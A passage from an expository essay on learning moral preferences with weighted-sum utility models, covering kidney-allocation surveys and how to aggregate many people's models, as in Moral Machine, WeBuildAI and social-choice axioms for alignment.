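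Both versions give the highest score, fixed at 1, to the 30-year-old who rarely drank and never had cancer. In the weighted sum, cancer multiplies a patient's score by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. The weights are the natural logarithms of these numbers, −1.23, −2.03 and −2.42, so being 70 counts about twice as much against a patient as cancer does. The published table seems to list several of these scores in the wrong rows. If the scores are matched to patients in order of ID number, they multiply as they should under the model. For example, a young patient with cancer who drank heavily then scores 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038.

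### What a weighted sum assumes

Suppose two patients have waited equally long for a kidney. One has two dependents and would gain 10 years of life, and the other has no dependents and would gain 20. If a person with a linear utility chooses the first patient when both have waited one year, she must also choose the first patient when both have waited seven years. The waiting time cancels when we subtract one patient's features from the other's, so it can't affect the trade-off between dependents and years of life.

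Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this property *preferential independence* in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Two features are preferentially independent of the rest if a person's choices between options that differ only in those two do not depend on the values of the others. If there are at least three features, every pair of them has this property and some technical conditions hold, then a utility function exists of the form

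U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ),

with a separate function for each feature. A linear utility also requires each of these functions to be a straight line. Someone who cares whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many, has an additive utility that isn't linear.

A linear model also implies that enough dependents can make up for any loss of life years, however large, because each additional dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score. A model in which the effect of dependents levels off can avoid this.

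Freedman and colleagues' separate scores allow a rough test of preferential independence. If the three features don't interact, cancer should make the same difference to every kind of patient. The table compares patients who differ only in whether they have had cancer, and gives the probability, calculated from the published scores, that a respondent chooses the one who hasn't.

| Both patients | Separate scores | Weighted sum |
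|---|---|---|
| 30 years old, rarely drank | 81% | 77% |
| 30 years old, drank heavily | 74% | 77% |
| 70 years old, rarely drank | 74% | 77% |
| 70 years old, drank heavily | 80% | 77% |

The weighted sum is never off by more than 4 percentage points. It does equally well for drinking (86 to 91 per cent, against 88) and for age (90 to 93 per cent, against 92). But the scores pool 289 people, so interactions that point in opposite directions for different people could cancel out. Each feature also had only two values, so the survey couldn't reveal a threshold or a curve.

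### When one factor changes the importance of another

In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan objects to a common way of arguing that assumes moral factors add up. To find out whether killing is worse than letting die, for instance, philosophers compare two cases that are otherwise identical and conclude that the moral difference between them holds everywhere. But killing may be worse than letting die in most cases and yet no worse when done in self-defence.

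Two of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed said that child dependents matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young. They took the patient's age as a sign of the children's age. Suppose such a person compares a patient who has a dependent and has waited three years with one who has no dependent and has waited four. She chooses the one with the dependent if both patients are 35, but the one who has waited longer if both are 65. The difference vectors (age, dependents, waiting time) are then (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), so no weights fit both choices, as with the left and right shoes.

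The standard reply is again to add a feature. If the analyst adds "number of dependents if the patient is under 50", a weighted sum can fit both answers. Some interactions can be removed without a new feature by taking logarithms of the existing ones. For example, a person might rank patients by the expected number of years gained, which is the number of years if the transplant succeeds multiplied by the probability that it does. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a weighted sum of the two logarithms puts the patients in the same order. Taking logarithms doesn't work if one factor can make another irrelevant or reverse its effect.

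Adding features to a weighted sum means estimating more weights. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses kidney comparisons that describe each patient by eight features, and fits a linear utility to each person's answers by logistic regression on the feature differences. Adding the squares and pairwise products of those features would raise the number of weights from 8 to 44. Allowing extra features also weakens the claim that moral judgements are weighted sums. If an analyst may invent any feature after seeing the answers, a weighted sum can fit every consistent ranking of a finite set of patients. The claim is testable only if we choose a short list of features beforehand.

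*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tests the short list directly. It fits a linear and a quadratic utility to each person's comparisons, both with a logistic loss and a penalty on long weight vectors, and measures how well each predicts answers held back from training. The kidney dataset was the only one where the quadratic utility did better on both accuracy and logistic loss. It improved predictions for 56 of the 77 people, more than chance would explain. This doesn't show that Kagan's kind of interaction is common, because a quadratic utility can also represent curved effects of individual features.

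One of Keswani and colleagues' participants said he gave more weight to time on the waiting list in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other ways. If he meant this literally, the weight depends on both patients together, and no added feature of a single patient can represent that interaction. However, a person with fixed weights could say the same thing, because waiting time makes up a larger share of the gap between the two totals when the other differences are small.

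### Thresholds and rules

Many participants in the interviews ignored differences that a linear utility would count. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. All participants had heard at the start that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and several gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range.

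Such thresholds are easy to include if the analyst knows about them. She can replace the number of dependents with a feature that is 1 if the patient has any dependents and 0 otherwise, or give each number its own weight, as conjoint analysts do with camera prices. But the thresholds vary from person to person, so the analyst has to ask about them or estimate them from the answers.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) included pairs in which one patient would lose years of life by having the transplant. The researchers assumed that no attentive participant would give that patient the kidney, and they discarded every session in which someone did. This attention check relied on a rule that permits no trade-offs, and their linear model contains no such rule. If a decade of life and a dependent each count for one point, a patient with two dependents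 who would lose a decade scores 1 and beats a patient with no dependents who would gain nothing.

We can treat such a rule as a constraint that removes ineligible patients before the weighted sum ranks the rest. Freedman and colleagues' program works similarly. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the patients' scores. It then searches for the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve this number. Without the constraint, the program might choose one transplant for a patient with a score of 1 over two transplants for patients with scores of 0.1 each. Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores to make this choice, because they had never asked people to compare different numbers of patients.

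With the constraint in place, the exact weights hardly mattered. In 20 simulations of five years each, about 62 per cent of patients received a kidney with or without the scores. The scores changed which patients received one, and those with the highest score did so nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, made very little difference. So people's answers needed to establish only the order of eight patients here, and an error in a trade-off rate would have mattered only if it changed that order.

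An analyst can also write a rule into the utility function by giving violations a very large negative weight. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that utility functions can represent many moral theories, including ones that don't judge acts by their consequences alone. But the analyst has to know the rule beforehand, because ordinary comparisons seldom test it. People's rules also have exceptions. One participant in the interviews valued time on the waiting list but said that a patient with one year to live "has to trump" someone who has waited ten years, which a strict rule favouring longer waits would not allow.

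### How often people change their answers

Learning preferences from choices only works if the choices reflect stable preferences. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking the same people to choose between patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Most were random, but six pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features shown in a different order.

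In the first study, each patient had four features: decades of life gained, child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day and past serious crimes. The second study used five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The researchers analysed the participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. They measured *stability*, which is how often a participant who saw the same pair repeatedly gave their more common answer, as a share of all their answers to that pair. Someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average.

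Stability was 99 per cent or higher for the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent for the three controversial pairs in the second study. In one of the controversial pairs, patient A would gain 10 years, had one dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Across all sessions, participants chose A 53 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

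Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with linear utilities to each participant's answers. On the controversial pairs, people whose weights gave the two patients similar totals changed their answers more often (the rank correlation between stability and the gap between the totals was 0.54). Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. We would expect both results if people compare two totals and make more errors when the totals are close. But the correlation comes partly from how the model was fitted, because the answers to the repeated pairs were also used to estimate the weights. If a person wavers between two patients, the model will tend to give those patients similar totals.

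The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Artificial person with a fixed rule | 90.3% | 89.3% |

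The last row shows how much disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since the artificial person never changed her rule. Real people agreed with themselves less often than she did, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. A person with constant weights who sometimes makes mistakes would also agree with herself less often than the artificial person, who made none.

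People agreed with themselves only about 5 points more than with other people, though this comparison understates the difference. The models used to compare different people were based on answers from all their sessions, so they contain less noise than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

Some changes of mind may be improvements. Four of the 20 people in the interviews changed an opinion while explaining it, for example about whether dependents should matter. An SVM trained on answers from before and after such a change would average the person's current view with one she has given up. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences repeatedly over time, so that deeply held views count for more than fleeting judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) continues the experiments with eight features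 per patient and again repeats six pairs twice in each session. Repeats within a session help to distinguish changes in moral views from noise, because a person is less likely to change her views within an hour than within a week.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969) that some people's choices systematically contradict every utility function. He asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize rose slightly as the chance of winning fell slightly. Some students chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first and last, where the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky had selected these students because they showed this tendency in a first test, so his result can't be used to estimate how common it is.

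One of Keswani and colleagues' participants described a rule like the driver's, which could also produce a cycle. She looked first at the years of life gained, and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, patient B would gain 17 and has one, and patient C would gain 14 and has two. Under this rule, she would prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C. The interviews were too short to show whether she would actually choose in a cycle.

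Before concluding that a person has cyclic preferences, we should ask whether chance could explain her answers. If she finds three patients equally deserving and chooses between each pair at random, she will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the Bradley–Terry model, any cycle contains at least one error.

Repeating the questions helps, but a cycle among someone's most frequent answers can still come from consistent rankings that change over time. She might rank the patients A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. She then prefers A to B on two of the three days, and likewise B to C and C to A. No single ranking contains more than two of these three preferences, so if she always follows some ranking, their frequencies can't add up to more than 2. If she makes each of the three choices 80 per cent of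 the time, the frequencies add up to 2.4, and switching between consistent rankings can't explain her answers. Boerstler and colleagues mention that their Bradley–Terry analysis assumes there are no cycles, and they leave the effect of this assumption to future work.

We also have a practical reason to look for the closest utility function, even if the cycle is real. When A, B and C all need the same kidney, any choice goes against one of her judgements, because for each patient she prefers another. We can use a weighted sum to choose a patient, but not to determine which judgement she ought to give up.

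### Patients whom a person cannot rank

A person may also feel unable to say that either patient has the stronger claim. Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), argues that this need not mean their claims are equal. Suppose someone can't choose between a patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years and a patient with no dependents who would gain 20. If their claims were exactly equal, an extra month of life for the first patient would make his claim stronger, but often it doesn't seem to. Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. A utility function can't represent parity, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

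A defender of utility functions could answer that the person is unsure which claim is stronger. The Bradley–Terry model predicts much the same behaviour. If a year of life has a weight of 0.1, adding a month to one of two tied patients raises the probability of choosing him from 50 to 50.2 per cent, which is too little to notice. Chang replies that uncertainty can't explain every case. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea is unlikely to be wrong about which she likes better, yet she can find that neither is better and that a slightly improved coffee still isn't better than the tea. Kidney cases leave more room for ignorance. Four interview participants said they wanted more information about the patients, and some of them thought it might change their decision.

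Another possible reply is to keep the weighted sums but replace the single weight vector with a range of weights. Suppose the person thinks that a dependent is worth between 5 and 15 years of life. We could say that she ranks one patient above another only if that patient has the higher total at every rate in this range. At 5 years per dependent, the two patients have totals of 15 and 20, and at 15 years the totals are 25 and 20, so she ranks neither first. An extra month for the first patient doesn't change this, just as Chang describes. Montazery and Wilson's most cautious rule has the same form, but its range reflects our uncertainty about the person's weights, whereas the range here describes her values.

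Most surveys hide such cases because they force people to choose. One participant in the interviews said that "in a spot of indecisiveness" he went with the number of years. An SVM would treat his answer like any other comparison. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied indecision instead of strict preference, using patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the outcome even when the person choosing is indifferent. A policy would still need a way to decide these cases, such as a lottery.

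### Why weighted sums predict so well

Despite these objections, linear models were among the best at predicting kidney choices in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. In that paper, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) compared many models on Boerstler and colleagues' data. They removed the repeated pairs, then trained a model for each of 15 participants from the first study and 40 from the second, using 70 per cent of the answers and testing on the rest. They averaged the results over 20 random divisions of the data. They also simulated five people who followed rules taken from the interviews, such as counting any number of dependents as one point.

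| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on feature differences | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Linear SVM | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model, logistic loss | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage model, hinge loss | 90% | 89% | 89% |

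The SVM used a squared hinge loss. It isn't quite a ranking SVM, because its inputs were the features of both patients rather than the differences between them. Cousins and colleagues' own two-stage model first learns how a person transforms each feature, which may depend on the value of one other feature, and then adds up the results. On real people, it was at most 1 point more accurate than logistic regression. Accuracy varied far more between people, with standard deviations of about 5 points.

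For the simulated people, whose rules had thresholds and other non-linear steps, the two-stage model gained 4 points. The additive model with curves also beat the linear ones on the simulated people but lost to them on the real ones. The simulated people gave 1,000 answers each, and the real ones fewer than 400 on average. Real people's judgements may be closer to linear than the simulated ones, or the flexible model may have had too few answers to learn from.

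The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for simple sums in "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979). He reviewed studies in which linear models usually predicted outcomes, such as students' later performance, better than experts did, even when the models' weights were far from the best ones. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave them. Adding up the applicants' standardised scores with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which features matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

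A weighted sum can also closely match the rankings given by a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a person gives 4 points to a patient with dependents, whatever the patient's life expectancy, and gives a patient without dependents 1 point for each decade of life gained, from one to three. She subtracts 1 point for two drinks a day and 2 points for four. Life expectancy matters only for patients without dependents, which is the kind of interaction Kagan describes. A weighted sum could instead give 1.9 points for having dependents and 0.45 points per decade, with the same deductions for drinking. These features allow 18 possible patients, and she prefers one patient in 130 of the 153 possible pairs. The weighted sum gives the same order in 127 of those 130 pairs, or 98 per cent.

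The weighted sum succeeds because each feature, whenever it affects her choice, affects it in the same direction. In one of the three errors, both patients would gain a decade of life. The first has dependents and had four drinks a day, and the second has no dependents and didn't drink. She prefers the first, but the weighted sum gives the second a higher score. A test on random pairs would rarely include such a case.

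### Prediction, reasoning and justice

The same example shows why accurate predictions are weak evidence of how a person reasons. If two patients both have dependents and the same drinking history, the person with this rule is indifferent to how long each would live, but the weighted sum always favours the one who would live longer. Her forced choices in these pairs would look like random errors, and an analyst who read the weights would conclude that she cares about life expectancy for every patient.

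One real participant in Cousins and colleagues' study had a similar pattern. According to the two-stage model, extra decades of life mattered to this person only when the patient had no dependents, and a first dependent counted for much more than a second. The two-stage model predicted 78 per cent of the person's answers and logistic regression 76 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between random divisions of the data. The logistic weights correctly showed that dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly at all, but they did not show the interaction or the threshold. The two-stage model's small advantage in prediction is weak evidence that the person really thought this way.

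People's own accounts partly support the weighted sum. At the end of the interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five strategies, including going with one's gut, following if-then rules, and weighting each feature and adding up the results. Many said the weighted strategy was closest to what they had done. They could say which features mattered more but gave no precise numbers when asked for the weights. Some also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Four participants had assigned points to the patients while making their choices, which is close to a weighted sum, but eight had based at least one difficult decision on a single feature.

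Whether a model needs to reason as the committee does depends on how it will be used. A hospital that only wanted to forecast the committee's decisions could accept a model that predicts them correctly by a different process. If the model is to decide for the committee, its errors will fall on particular kinds of patient, such as the heavy drinker with dependents in the example. Keswani and colleagues also argue that people won't trust a system that weighs moral factors differently from them, even if it usually reaches the same decision.

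Dawes's evidence doesn't apply to the question of justice. His models and experts both predicted outcomes that researchers could later observe and use to check which was more accurate. No later observation can show who should have received a kidney. We can only compare the model's answers with the person's own, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce her mistakes and prejudices along with her values.

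Part of Dawes's case does apply. He also reported that a linear model fitted to an expert's judgements often predicts the outcome better than the expert, because it leaves out the expert's random errors. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people departed from their usual choice on the controversial pairs about one time in eight. A fixed set of weights would always make the same choice between the same two patients, and it seems fairer for a patient's chances not to depend on someone's mood. But some of the weights may be unjust, and a consistent program would apply an unjust weight in every case. Several people in the interviews worried, for example, that counting obesity would be unfair to patients whose obesity has genetic or economic causes.

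The size of a weight can also mislead someone who reads it as a moral claim. Freedman and colleagues' separate scores were 1 for the young, healthy patient who rarely drank and 0.24 for the same patient with cancer. They warn that this doesn't mean saving the first is more than four times as important. The scores describe how often people pick one patient over another, and nearly everyone would pick the healthier of two otherwise identical patients, even if they thought saving that patient was only slightly more important. Freedman and colleagues also don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients, donors and others affected by the decisions.

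## Combining many people's weights in moral decisions

A hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, even if the members of its committee weigh age and health differently. Freedman and colleagues handled such differences by fitting one set of weights to the answers of 289 people. Other researchers have fitted a separate linear utility to each person and then combined the results.

### Averaging the weights of 1.3 million people

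Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car should sacrifice when its brakes fail. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, one of the site's creators, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. He and others nevertheless proposed using the answers to automate such decisions.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the total number of victims, and the number of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.

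Noothigattu and colleagues fitted one weight vector per person with the *Thurstone–Mosteller model*, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person's utility for each outcome varies randomly around a weighted sum, following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ(w·d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss for each comparison is −ln Φ(w·d). They averaged all 1.3 million vectors because a car has only a split second to decide, too little time to consult every person's model.

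As in short consumer surveys, 14 answers are too few to determine so many weights, and some set of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers. When one does, the length of that person's weight vector depends on when the program stops, because the procedure Noothigattu and colleagues describe has no penalty on long vectors. People with longer vectors have more influence on the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues hope that much of the noise cancels out across people. In simulations with 20 people and 10 features, 30 comparisons per person were enough to identify the group's choice among five options 84.3 per cent of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6 per cent.

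For the real data, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the decisions of the averaged weights with a vote by the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how often averaging matches voting, not how accurately either method predicts people's answers. The researchers couldn't check either method against what 1.3 million people would choose, and they report nothing about what participants thought of their models. They also acknowledge that some features, such as gender and profession, may not belong in such a decision, and that others, such as the probability of death, are missing.

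### Letting models vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked far fewer people many more questions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose each donation's recipient by hand, and 20 per cent of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations. Choosing a nearby recipient saves volunteers time, but one farther away may need the food more.

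The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. The features were travel time, the type of food, the recipient's size, the time since it last received a donation, the number of donations it had recently received, and the poverty rate, income and access to food in the area it serves.

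Lee and colleagues fitted a linear utility to each participant's answers, again with the Thurstone–Mosteller model. They also tried Joachims's ranking SVM and report that it predicted less well, but give no figures. Adding squared features lowered accuracy slightly, even though several participants favoured medium-sized organisations, a preference that a single weight on size can't represent.

Participants also wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature. Lee and colleagues tested these rules and the learned models on 50 new comparisons per person. Among the 14 people with results, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of the answers on average, and the hand-written rules 78 per cent. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 per cent.

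After seeing both models without being told which was which, 10 of 15 participants said the learned model represented their views better. Many had retrained it after writing their rules, so it may have reflected their more recent thinking. Some of those who preferred their own rules objected to some of the learned weights, such as one that always favoured larger organisations. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his own rule, even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case decisions.

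The weights also depended on how people were asked. One staff member thought about practical matters such as travel time when she compared recipients, but gave more points to poverty and income when she wrote her rule. She chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the recipients. The program combines the rankings with the *Borda count*, which gives each recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it. On average, participants gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each of the three staff models therefore counted for about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the six donor models for fewer than 2. The people who eat the food had no models, and Lee and colleagues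 relied on the recipient organisations to represent them.

Lee and colleagues then ran the program on 1,760 past donations. It spread the donations more evenly than the staff had and chose recipients in poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 per cent instead of 18.3. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation included only some of the constraints that staff had faced, so the real improvement may be smaller. In practice, the program suggests twelve recipients and a person makes the final choice. Participants generally considered the process fair, but one volunteer said she trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

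### Pooling, averaging and voting can disagree

Researchers can fit one model to everyone's comparisons, as Freedman and colleagues did. They can also fit a model for each person, then average the weights or let the models vote. Suppose two people each have the weights (0.7, 0.3) and a third has (0, 1). A proposed change adds one unit of the first feature and removes two units of the second, so d = (1, −2). The first two people each score it 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and favour it, while the third scores it −2 and opposes it.

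| Method | Decision on the change |
|---|---|
| Vote | accept, by two votes to one |
| Average the weights | reject, with a score of −0.6 |
| Pool the answers, if the survey only asks about this change | accept, with a probability of 67% |
| Pool the answers, if the difference vectors point in all directions equally often | reject |

Averaging the weights gives (0.47, 0.53). This is equivalent to averaging the three utilities, and (0.1 + 0.1 − 2)/3 = −0.6, so the third person's strong objection outweighs the mild support of the other two. But this assumes that making each person's weights add up to 1 puts everyone on the same scale, and people's choices can't confirm that. If we multiplied the first two people's weights by 11, they would still make the same choices, but the average utility of the change would become positive. Keeping the lengths of the fitted weight vectors instead would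 give more influence to people who choose consistently, and they may not have the most at stake.

The pooled rows use the logistic loss and assume that people answer without error. If difference vectors point in all directions equally often, the fitted weight vector has the same direction as the average of everyone's weight vectors, each first scaled to length 1. In the example, this direction is about (0.61, 0.60), so the model rejects the change. The pooled result therefore depends on which questions are in the survey, even if nobody's values change.

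Voting requires no common scale, but it ignores how strongly people feel. With more than two options, the winner under the Borda count can also depend on options that have no chance of winning. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins, but if we remove u and v, y wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A single averaged weight vector avoids this problem because it gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the others.

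In the Moral Machine data, averaging and voting nearly always agreed. We would expect this if people's weight vectors were spread symmetrically around their average, because a majority would then prefer whichever option the average weights score higher. The weights in the three-person example are not symmetric. The methods are most likely to disagree when a minority has very different values from everyone else, and that minority has the most to lose from the choice of method.

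Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, given their averaged model, all common voting rules accept the option with the highest averaged utility as a winner. That model describes the population as random variation around one set of weights, so the theorem doesn't show that different voting rules would agree if applied to the individual models.

### Raters who differ in unrecorded ways

When researchers pool comparisons, they often don't record who gave which answer or why. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences an answer but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater received.

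In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Suppose all users value essay tips at 1, while 80 per cent value information about the grant at 0 and the other 20 per cent value it at 10. The average utility is then 1 for the tips and 2 for the information. But the pooled data only show that 80 per cent of users prefer the tips, so the model ranks the tips higher.

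With more options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled answers ranks the options by their Borda count. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a separate score u for each option instead of a weighted sum of features. At the minimum of the loss, every option a satisfies

Σ p(a, b) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(u(b) − u(a))) + k·u(a),

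where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, both sums cover all the options b, and k is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. The left side is the Borda count up to a constant factor. The right side increases with u(a), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Pooling therefore has the weaknesses of the Borda count, even though nobody chose Borda as the voting rule. In the example with five options, u and v could be slightly worse copies of x, and adding them to the data made x win. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a 2025 result that weighting the comparisons suitably can make the Bradley–Terry loss robust to such copies.

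Raters can also benefit from lying. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who like B best pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 points and B wins. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a problem in their food-donation program, because each participant's model affects many unpredictable decisions. But they note that researchers would need to test this in practice.

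If the company knew each user's income, it could add features that multiply income by other features, letting the weights vary with income as with the job seeker's age. When the context is unknown, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option. A wide range may mean that raters disagree, and a cautious program can avoid options that some raters would score very low.

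### When pooled weights overrule everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when the pooled model has to be a weighted sum of features.

They assume that each person has a linear utility and ranks all the options by it. A procedure then has to combine these rankings into one that some weight vector can produce. They consider two main requirements, or *axioms*:

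- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone ranks a above b, the combined ranking also puts a above b.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weights can produce that ranking, the procedure must return it.

Both can fail with only four options. Suppose three people judge organisations by their number of clients (in hundreds) and the local poverty rate (in units of 10 percentage points). Two people have the weights (1, 3), and the third, who prefers smaller organisations, has (−1, 0.5). The last column of the table shows the scores from a logistic model fitted to everyone's answers on all six pairs.

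| Organisation | Clients | Poverty rate | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 20% | 9 | −2 | 1.40 |
| B | 200 | 20% | 8 | −1 | 1.08 |
| C | 100 | 10% | 4 | −0.5 | 0.542 |
| D | 98 | 10.1% | 4.01 | −0.475 | 0.538 |

All three people prefer D to C, but the pooled model, with weights of about (0.32, 0.22), ranks C above D, so it also departs from the majority's ranking of A, B, D, C. The weights depend mainly on the two-to-one splits on the other five pairs, where the organisations differ a lot. Because C and D are very similar, their difference vector is very short, and the unanimous answers about them hardly affect the weights.

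Ge and colleagues prove that such cases exist for a wide range of convex losses, including the logistic loss and the SVM's hinge loss. The hinge loss ranks these four organisations correctly but fails on others. Their theorem covers the total loss without the SVM's penalty on long weight vectors. A large enough C makes that penalty negligible, so an SVM trained on pooled comparisons can fail in the same way.

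Averaging the individual weights always satisfies Pareto optimality, because if w·d is positive for every person, its average is positive too. But averaging can violate majority consistency, as it did when two people favoured a change and the averaged weights rejected it. It also requires a good estimate of each person's weights, and 14 answers are too few for that.

Ge and colleagues also considered fitting the weights to the majority's preference on each pair, ignoring the size of the majority. This satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that any procedure that uses only the majority's preferences and returns a linear utility sometimes violates Pareto optimality.

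Their own rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, satisfies both axioms. It first gives each option a *Copeland score*, the number of other options that a majority considers worse. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring remaining option that meets one condition: some weight vector must produce the ranking so far, including that option, and respect every unanimous preference. Linear programming can check whether such weights exist. In the example, A, B, D and C have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the weights (1, 3) produce this order, so the rule returns it.

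Applying the rule requires knowing the majority's preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Few surveys ask enough questions for this, though Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the answers from a sample or from models of each person. They present their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule would work better in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tests a different algorithm for learning linear utilities on simulated and real preferences. The algorithm's rankings violate the two axioms less often than those of a linear Bradley–Terry model, but finding an efficient version for large numbers of options remains an open problem.

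The axioms also don't protect minorities. In the college chatbot example, 80 per cent of users prefer essay tips to information about the grant, so a rule that satisfies majority consistency must rank the tips higher.

### How much a single ranking costs

One response to these problems is to give up on a common set of weights, as a chatbot can when it uses a personalised reward model to give each user different answers. But a food donation can go to only one organisation, and the passengers and pedestrians in a crash can't each have their own policy. Someone has to choose a single ranking in such cases, even though every method has drawbacks. It is still useful to know how much people lose by the compromise.

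In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that when one policy must serve several types of user, the best one maximises the average of the types' utilities. Ordinary pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to find this policy, but even a little information about the raters helps. With feedback from every type and enough data, a program can learn the best policy. However, they prove that no loss function for training the policy directly on this feedback can both guarantee that result and use the data efficiently.

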